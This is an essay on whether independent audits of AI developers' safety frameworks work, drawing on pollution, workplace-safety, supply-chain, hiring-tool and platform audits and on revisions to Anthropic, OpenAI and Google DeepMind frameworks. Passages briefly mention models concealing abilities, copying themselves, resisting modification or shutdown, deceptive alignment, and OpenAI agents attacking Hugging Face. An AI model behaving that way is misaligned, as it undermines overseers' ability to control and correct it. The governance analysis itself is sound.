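Real detection rates are not available, so this example uses invented ones to show what a second check would have to do to be worthwhile. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 model releases (20%) involve a serious lapse, and that documentation review catches 30% of those lapses and never wrongly accuses a company. The review catches 60 lapses and misses 140. Those 140 releases pass along with the 800 that have no lapse, so a release that passes still has a 140 in 940 chance, or about 15%, of involving a serious lapse.

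Now suppose an auditor examines the 940 releases that passed, 140 of which have lapses. If the auditor has access to test logs, internal messages and staff, and catches 98 of the lapses (70%), 42 remain among 842 releases, or about 5%. If the auditor only rereads the same documents and catches 7 (5%), 133 remain among 933 releases, or about 14%.

| Checks the release has passed | Releases with an undetected lapse | All releases that pass | Chance of a lapse |
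|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Documentation review | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| Documentation review and an audit with new evidence | 42 | 842 | 5.0% |
| Documentation review and an audit of the same documents | 133 | 933 | 14.3% |

The chance of a lapse after a clean check is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), where *p* is the chance before the check and *d* is the share of the remaining lapses that the check catches. For the documentation review, *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.3. For the audit that follows, *p* is 0.149, and *d* is 0.7 or 0.05.

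Both auditors are independent of the company and both issue a clean report. The report based on new evidence reduces the chance of a lapse by about ten percentage points, while the one based on rereading what the regulator has already seen reduces it by less than one. Independence still affects whether an auditor looks hard and reports honestly, but an honest auditor with no new evidence will usually reach the same conclusion as the regulator.

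An audit's overall success rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose an audit would catch 100 of the original 200 lapses. If those include all 60 that the documents already revealed, the audit adds only 40 and leaves about an 11% chance of a lapse. If it is equally likely to catch any lapse, it adds 70 and leaves about an 8% chance. Regulators should ask which lapses an audit finds that the documents don't reveal.

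The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that assuming no false alarms is also generous to documentation review. If the review wrongly flagged one in ten of the 800 releases without a lapse, its 80 false alarms would outnumber its 60 correct flags. Internal records would then help clear innocent companies as well as catch guilty ones.

The 70% figure is the most doubtful, because an auditor with excellent access can still look in the wrong place. An auditor who spent all of 2025 examining how Anthropic protected its model weights would have seen plenty of new evidence but never learned that the contractors' filters were off.

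## Whether independent checks change what firms do

A check can improve safety even if it finds no lapses, if companies behave better because they expect to be checked. Nobody has measured this effect among AI developers, but researchers have measured it in factories and other workplaces, where they could sample waste water or count injuries. When a check helps, the gain may come from the check itself, from the checker's independence or from the penalty for failing it. An AI regulator needs to know which of these matter, because it may be able to copy only some of them.

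### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to commission an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules the plant chose and paid the auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois.

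The system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

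Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could not reward a kind report.
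3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% were over it when the colleges measured. The auditors had also placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

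The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Auditor chosen and paid by the plant | Auditor assigned at random and paid by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
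| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was over it | About 34% | About 8% |

Under the old rules, a regulator with no audit would have expected 44% of readings to be over the limit, and one with a favourable report from an auditor the plant had chosen would still have expected 34%. Under the new rules, a favourable report lowered the expected share from 38% to 8%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

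About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was most likely to bring these penalties. Making auditors independent led them to report honestly, but pollution probably fell because the regulator was willing to act on their reports.

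The experiment has limits. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' readings jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Two years may have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to learn to collude.

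Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment in which the Gujarat regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Increasing inspections alone raised compliance only slightly. The regulator normally targets plants it suspects, and simulations suggest that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. For AI, this supports using model reports to decide what to inspect. Some random checks would still be necessary, since no document would have led an official to the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off.

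### State safety inspections in California

The best-known study of workplace safety checks examined inspections by California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA. Its inspectors enforce legal standards, and companies neither choose nor pay them. The study therefore tests independent checks backed by law, and provides little evidence about how a private auditor would perform.

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Levine (2012) told Congress in testimony titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced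 employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. AI regulators should expect a similar effect. If developers report more broken promises in the first years of an audit law, the most likely reason is that they have started looking for them.

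The California study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial. The researchers didn't know which firms were in the pool Cal/OSHA drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate.

Studies of federal inspections have produced less consistent results. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a lottery among 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces. Over four years, the workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that led to days off work. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

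The published version of that research, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported 9% fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. The two figures differ partly because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Inspectors never reached about 20% of the selected workplaces, and they visited about 24% of the others within the next three years.

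*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on the federal priority list. It estimated a much larger effect, but only for workplaces near that rate, and found less evidence of an effect on a broader measure of injuries. It also noted that most earlier studies found little or no effect.

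| Inspections | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1996–2006 | 409 randomly inspected firms and 409 matched firms | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Federal lottery, first analysis | Workplaces the lottery selected and those it didn't | 3% fewer injuries with days off work |
| Federal lottery, published analysis | The same lottery, estimating the effect of each inspection | 9% fewer serious injuries |
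| Federal priority list | Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff | About 20% fewer injuries with days off, restricted work or a transfer |

Inspections probably do prevent some injuries, then, but a regulator shouldn't expect one visit to transform a company.

A systematic review by Canada's Institute for Work & Health found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to a citation or fine, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Part of this difference may arise because inspectors fine firms where they find violations. Those firms have more to fix, so their injuries might fall further even if the fine had no effect. Reviewers also disagree about the quality of the research. Public Health Law Research reports that a 2013 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical and public health evidence, rated it low or very low.

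In the Canadian review, the possibility of an inspection had a weaker effect. This is less of a problem for AI, because a regulator overseeing five or ten frontier developers could inspect all of them every year, while one overseeing tens of thousands of workplaces can visit only a few. The review also found that the first inspection improves compliance most. Later inspections might remain more useful at an AI developer, because the company will have new models and safeguards by then and could make new mistakes with them.

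The outcome measure is much harder to apply to AI. AI catastrophes, unlike workplace injuries, are too rare for any study to show that adherence assessments reduced them by 9%. Researchers could count skipped tests or disabled safeguards instead, but they would then have to argue that fewer of these means less danger.

### Who pays the factory auditor

Large clothing and electronics brands write codes of conduct for their suppliers and have auditors check whether factories comply. These audits resemble adherence assessments more closely than pollution audits do, because a company sets the standard rather than the law. Unlike AI developers, however, the brands write rules for other companies' factories rather than for themselves.

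Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

- The supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand.
- A member of the audit team had audited the same factory before.
- The team had less experience or less training.
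- Everyone on the team was a man.

These results come from comparing existing audits, not from an experiment, and nobody re-checked the factories to see whether the audits were accurate. Suppliers that pay for their own audits could also differ from other suppliers in other ways. But the finding about payment fits the Gujarat results, where re-checks showed that auditors paid by the plants were hiding violations. It also fits the accounts of some auditors, who told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones by phone or in a separate email to keep them out of the report.

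The finding about repeat visits has at least two explanations, both of which Short and colleagues expected. Auditors who return may grow friendly with managers. They may also make the innocent mistake of looking mainly where they found problems last time, which leaves the same places unexamined every year. A new team would look at different things, which helps if the worst lapse is somewhere nobody has thought to look.

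Favourable audits have preceded disasters. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, both of which the standard prohibited. Noticing a locked fire door takes no specialist knowledge, so better auditing methods would not necessarily have helped.

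Even accurate supply-chain audits may not improve working conditions. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, write that it is unclear whether codes and monitoring raise labour standards, though they identify conditions that make improvement more likely. A brand can stop buying from a bad factory, but it may not want to if the factory is cheap and reliable. Similarly, an AI developer's board could be tempted not to act on an unfavourable audit if the model is profitable.

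### Choosing an auditor for an AI developer

Illinois lets firms hire and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Gujarat also had safeguards, yet its auditors misreported more than a quarter of readings. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, as are California's rules on conflicts of interest, but a flat fee doesn't remove the problem if the client can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

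Outright fabrication may be less common in AI audits. In Gujarat, some audit reports sold for as little as $200, sometimes presumably without anyone visiting the chimney. A Big Four firm or an organisation like METR has a reputation worth far more than one contract. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives when a few well-known firms dominate a market, but add that recent American financial history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

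A reputable auditor can be lenient without lying. It can sample the well-run teams or accept a manager's explanation a little too quickly. Either choice would be hard to prove dishonest, and a developer looking for its next auditor would notice both.

The Gujarat remedy could work for AI with some changes. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign each of them an auditor from an approved list. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the assignment would not be very random, and some pairings would be impossible because the auditor already works for the developer. The arrangement would still prevent developers from rewarding auditors for leniency.

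Yearly reassignment would probably be a mistake, because an auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason. A compulsory change of auditor every three years would be a reasonable compromise between keeping someone who knows the company and bringing in someone new, as the supply-chain research supports. The same trade-off applies to the METR staff embedded at Anthropic, who will understand the company much better than a visitor could but may share more of its assumptions after a few years.

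Re-checks would be cheaper to copy than random assignment, and they are probably more neglected. Suppose an auditor reports on 40 promises and wrongly passes four of them. If a second team re-examines each finding with a probability of 20%, it has about a 59% chance of re-examining at least one of the four. That should worry an auditor who knows that a false pass could end its approval. The second team would not need to repeat the whole audit, since it could check whether the same logs support the findings it re-examines.

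Like the audits themselves, re-checks would work best for dated, specific commitments, such as running a listed test before release.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to identify this kind of hazard, and an independent adviser had been involved in producing it.

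The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official inquiry's judgement that preparing the safety case was the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

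Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The inquiry concluded that the accident was avoidable. It blamed BAE Systems and the ministry, and found that QinetiQ shared the responsibility.

The people involved had enough time and had procedures to follow. But according to the inquiry, as quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), they widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The inquiry also said that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

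An assessor checking adherence would have found that the Nimrod had both a safety case and an independent adviser. The adviser's independence didn't help, because independence removes a reason to be lenient but doesn't make anyone examine the fuel pipes. The penalties were public criticism of ten named people, three years after the crash.

The Nimrod case shows that a safety case, an outside adviser and a government customer can all fail together when they share an assumption. But it is a single case, studied because the aircraft crashed, so it can't show how often safety cases and advisers prevent accidents.

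AI developers can also mistake a record without accidents for proof of safety, and after far less time than the Nimrod's 30 years. Weeks of public use without a major incident partly reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. Such a record is real evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones, as the Nimrod's was, and a new model or tool can make it out of date.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, many of which went beyond safety cases. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an account of the inquiry by the consultancy Risktec, lists six qualities he wanted safety cases to have, including that they should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". The last is awkward for supporters of outside review, but Haddon-Cave had a good reason for it, since engineers who write their own safety case are more likely to use it. An AI regulator would still want outsiders to challenge the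 argument once the developer's engineers had written it, and to have enough time and access to find flaws.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers AI but not catastrophic risk. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

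The basic audit method is simple and mature, so immaturity doesn't explain the law's problems. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 conventionally treated as a warning sign of discrimination.

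For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found published audits from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some didn't use such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, a judgment it largely leaves to employers. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the rules.

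Employers had little incentive to publish their audits. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). An employer whose audit suggested discrimination could reasonably fear that publishing it would lead to a lawsuit costing far more. Few applicants would notice if the employer didn't publish. Researchers at Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

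The city's own checks were also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the criticisms included mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. City officials had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has promised to improve.

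For AI, that comparison is the most useful part of the case. Two public bodies examined the same companies and reached very different results, so a regulator's clean review may reflect its methods more than the companies' conduct. Without the Comptroller's review, the city could have cited its finding of one problem among 32 companies as evidence that employers were complying.

Some of New York's difficulties shouldn't recur with frontier developers. Illinois officials will have only a few companies to watch, and they can easily tell if one hasn't published an audit. The Illinois penalties are also much harder to ignore than New York's $500. But developers could still have discretion in a different form, because they decide which of their models and safeguards their frameworks cover.

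### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest recent parallel to what Illinois plans. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. As with frontier AI, the rules cover a small number of rich technology companies whose products change constantly. Auditors must judge how well each company assesses and reduces "systemic" risks, and they also check whether it has kept commitments made under voluntary codes of conduct.

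The Act has stronger reporting rules than Illinois does. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor couldn't test something or reach an opinion, the report must explain why, so readers don't mistake a gap in the audit for a pass. A company that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The company can redact the public version of the report, but the European Commission gets the full version.

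The platform chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a familiar conflict of interest. The Act limits this conflict by barring auditors who have recently sold the platform related services, requiring a new auditor after ten years and forbidding fees that depend on the result. Gujarat's limit on repeat audits was three years.

There is not yet evidence that the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act change what platforms do. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, Elon Musk's social network. But the audits didn't prompt the Commission's investigation, which began in December 2023, about a year before platforms published their first audit reports. Audits may have led companies to fix problems quietly, but this is difficult to measure because the Act requires audits of every platform above a certain size, leaving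 no similar unaudited group for comparison.

The Commission could borrow Gujarat's approach and test a random sample of auditors' positive findings itself each year, using its power to inspect platforms and demand access to their data and algorithms. If most of the findings held up, officials could have more confidence in the rest. If they didn't, the Commission would know which auditors to stop relying on before Illinois companies start hiring them in 2028.

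## Whether checking promises leads firms to promise less

An AI developer can rewrite the framework that an auditor will measure it against, whereas a factory in Gujarat couldn't change the legal limit for particles in its smoke. A company that expects a strict check can improve its chances of passing by keeping more of its promises or by making weaker ones. Critics of adherence assessments worry that companies will weaken their promises, because editing a document takes less work than running tests.

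### How an audit rewards both responses

Suppose a company has promised to run a test before every release, and has a 20% chance of skipping it at least once in a year. The penalty is $1 million. An outsider has a 10% chance of discovering the lapse without an audit and a 60% chance with one. The company could hire staff to cut its chance of a lapse to 5%, or reword the promise so that the chance of a provable lapse falls to 2%. All of these numbers are invented.

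| The company's response | Expected penalty without an audit | Expected penalty with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Hire staff | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Reword the promise | $2,000 | $12,000 |

The audit makes hiring staff and rewording the promise each six times as valuable to the company. Rewording takes only a few hours of a lawyer's time, which costs far less than staff, so this company would reword. To get better conduct from audits, a regulator has to make rewording more expensive. The embarrassment of failing an audit has the same effect as a fine.

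Audits can also push companies to make clearer promises. If a reviewer reports that a promise was too vague to test, the vague wording exposes the company to criticism instead of protecting it.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy noticed that its threshold for automated research could mean either that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress or only that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant the pace of progress. These readers had no special access to the company and no power over it, so a reviewer with both might achieve more.

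However, the pace of progress is probably harder to double, since researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected what it had intended. Even so, its models will probably reach the clearer threshold later than the old one. A reviewer who asks only for clarity may get a promise that is clearer but less demanding.

### What Anthropic changed after checking itself

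Anthropic's self-assessment of October 2024 is the closest thing to a test of whether checking promises leads firms to promise less, because the company disclosed four lapses and published a new version of its policy on the same day.

| What Anthropic had missed | What the new version contained |
|---|---|
| A three-month deadline for tests, by three days | A six-month interval, more clearly defined |
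| The autonomy tasks named in the policy | No tests fixed in advance, but a duty to argue that a model is well short of each threshold |
| Basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | A general duty to match the effort an attacker might make, instead of a set amount of computing power |
| A safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale | Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the model |

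All four changes made the policy more flexible, and Anthropic said one lesson of its review was the need for "more flexibility". It had reasonable grounds, having found that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet calculate a safety margin with confidence. Matching an attacker's effort may even be a higher standard than using a set amount of computing power. But in almost every case, an assessor would find it harder to prove a breach of the new text than of the old.

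This was one company checking itself, with no risk of a penalty. It shows that a mild check can lead to both clearer definitions and looser requirements.

### Which promises changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, and stopped specifically evaluating persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

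OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as setting stronger requirements for reducing risks. But OpenAI could demand more of its safeguards and still allow itself to release more dangerous models.

Google DeepMind mostly added risks to its framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) lists deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control, among the risks in the February 2025 version. In September, five months after OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation and explained that the addition built on its own research. It also expanded its treatment of models that might resist being modified or shut down.

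*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 version, notes that it was the only version the company published without a press release. This made any changes easier to miss, though it doesn't mean the text was weaker. The framework also sets "recommended" security for each dangerous level of ability, and an assessor can't easily find a company in breach of a recommendation.

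Anthropic made smaller changes in March and May 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance, which it called unnecessarily complex, and added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May it decided that its ASL-3 security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger.

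The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave up both its promise to pause and its commitment to protect future models against theft by the most capable states. That protection is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept its higher safety levels and defined them so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it admitted that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. GovAI preferred this admission to leaving promises in the policy that Anthropic wouldn't follow. The admission is also better for regulators, because they can see which protections are missing.

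Some of Anthropic's most precise targets are now in the Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic also specified the report it would use to judge success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Companies may find it easier to be precise when the only penalty for failure is some embarrassment. If a regulator fined Anthropic for missing Roadmap goals, next year's goals might be vaguer.

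### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy has always contained an escape clause. According to GovAI, in 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar clause, and Fortune reported that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model under it if a rival had already released a similar one. Homewood and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta also defined acceptable risk relative to its competitors' releases.

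In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic makes some of its strongest promises depend on rivals too. They concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

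Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition applies. An assessor working only at Anthropic would have the same problem. They could check whether the company had looked for evidence about its rivals, but not whether it had judged those rivals correctly.

Reliable assessments of whether Anthropic's rivals adhere to their safety frameworks could supply the missing evidence and trigger Anthropic's promise to match them, in which case checking would make the promise more demanding.

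### Why the companies made these changes

Several changes came just as an existing promise was about to cost the company something.

| Change | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops evaluating persuasion, April 2025 | Its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, the highest level its old rules let it release |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | It began applying the standard that month |
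| Anthropic replaces its lower threshold for automated research, February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework, August 2026 | Astra seemed likely to be Critical, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |

The third change looks the most convenient for Anthropic. If a model had reached the old threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It no longer promises that explanation, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same information.

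But companies also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, and even a laboratory trial didn't settle whether they were dangerous. A company that honestly found its thresholds unclear would rewrite them at about the same time as a company trying to avoid them, so the timing can't show why a company made the change.

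OpenAI's changes in 2026 went in the other direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to halt an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. An assessor could use logs to test whether staff follow this rule, but OpenAI announced it in a blog post, and an adherence assessment might not cover it until it is in the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the existing framework dates from 2023.

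Fear of legal penalties can't easily explain the changes of 2024 and early 2025, because no law yet required these companies to follow their frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the law could have contributed, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

The laws have more clearly affected where companies put their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both now use a separate document for their legal duties. This may let them keep ambitious promises in their voluntary frameworks without risking a fine, but it may also leave regulators enforcing the weaker document. Anthropic's vague sentence about "regularly" testing its security controls comes from its legal framework, though one sentence doesn't establish a pattern.

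The evidence for competition is better, because Anthropic itself gave it as a reason. Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and reports that it also cited a lack of effective regulation. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation but not a wrong one. According to GovAI, another of Anthropic's reasons was that the company had an incentive not to declare a model above a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

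Competition doesn't always weaken promises. In early 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company introduced safety cases and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though its stricter requirements slow releases. A serious incident had given OpenAI a strong reason to do so.

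None of these changes is known to have followed an outside adherence assessment. Companies have rewritten promises that became burdensome or unclear, and it is reasonable to expect an audit to add to the pressure to do so, though nobody knows by how much.

### What an assessor can do with a sentence

Two sentences from Anthropic's current policy show how much depends on wording.

The first is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Anthropic published one in February 2026, when the rule took effect, and another on 14 August. An assessor could conclude from the dates alone that it had met the six-month limit. But the February report, though on time, missed the disabled filters on the contractor platforms, so a promise that is easy to test may not be the one that matters most.

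The second covers situations outside Anthropic's commitments about rivals, in which "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". An assessor might find records of a meeting at which executives discussed a pause, but couldn't tell whether ten minutes of discussion counted as strong consideration. If there were no records, the assessor could report a lack of evidence, but not a breach.

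Anthropic could make this promise testable and still keep its freedom to decide whether to pause. It could promise that, within two weeks of any Risk Report that found a high level of risk, its chief executive would explain in writing why the company had or hadn't paused. The assessor could then check whether the explanation existed and when the chief executive wrote it, but not whether it was good.

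Anthropic still promises a yearly outside review, but only of its "main procedural commitments". The review should therefore cover whether Anthropic met the deadline for Risk Reports, but probably not whether it ought to have paused.

### Making weak promises more expensive

Legislators can set minimum contents for frameworks. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, it included harmful manipulation in its framework for legal compliance, very likely because the EU's Code requires signatories to address it. But OpenAI chose to rely mainly on monitoring after release to manage that risk. Legislators can more easily get a firm to cover a subject than to make a strong promise about it.

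The law could also require each important commitment to name a trigger, an action, a deadline and a responsible person. Companies would still decide how much to promise, but they could no longer use grand wording to make a modest promise look ambitious.

If every promise had to be measurable, companies might leave out dangers that nobody can measure yet. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 update, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable threats. For dangers that can't yet be measured, a regulator could accept a written judgement with reasons.

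A common standard would deal with competition more directly, because a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage against a careless one. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how to enforce this. They also want to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, so companies could still argue over whether they had reached a level.

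Requiring companies to publish their reasons for changes, as the EU's Code and state laws do in different ways, adds little burden and is worth doing. But Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite of its safety framework at length and still went ahead with it. GovAI became more positive after studying the explanation, while some other people lost trust in the company's commitments.

The explanations would be more useful if companies also had to state whether they were complying with the old framework on the day they changed it, and whether any model was close to a threshold the change affected. Auditors could then grade the past year's conduct against both the previous framework and the current one. This would add little work, since auditors would already have the records, and it would stop a company from hiding a lapse by deleting the promise it broke.

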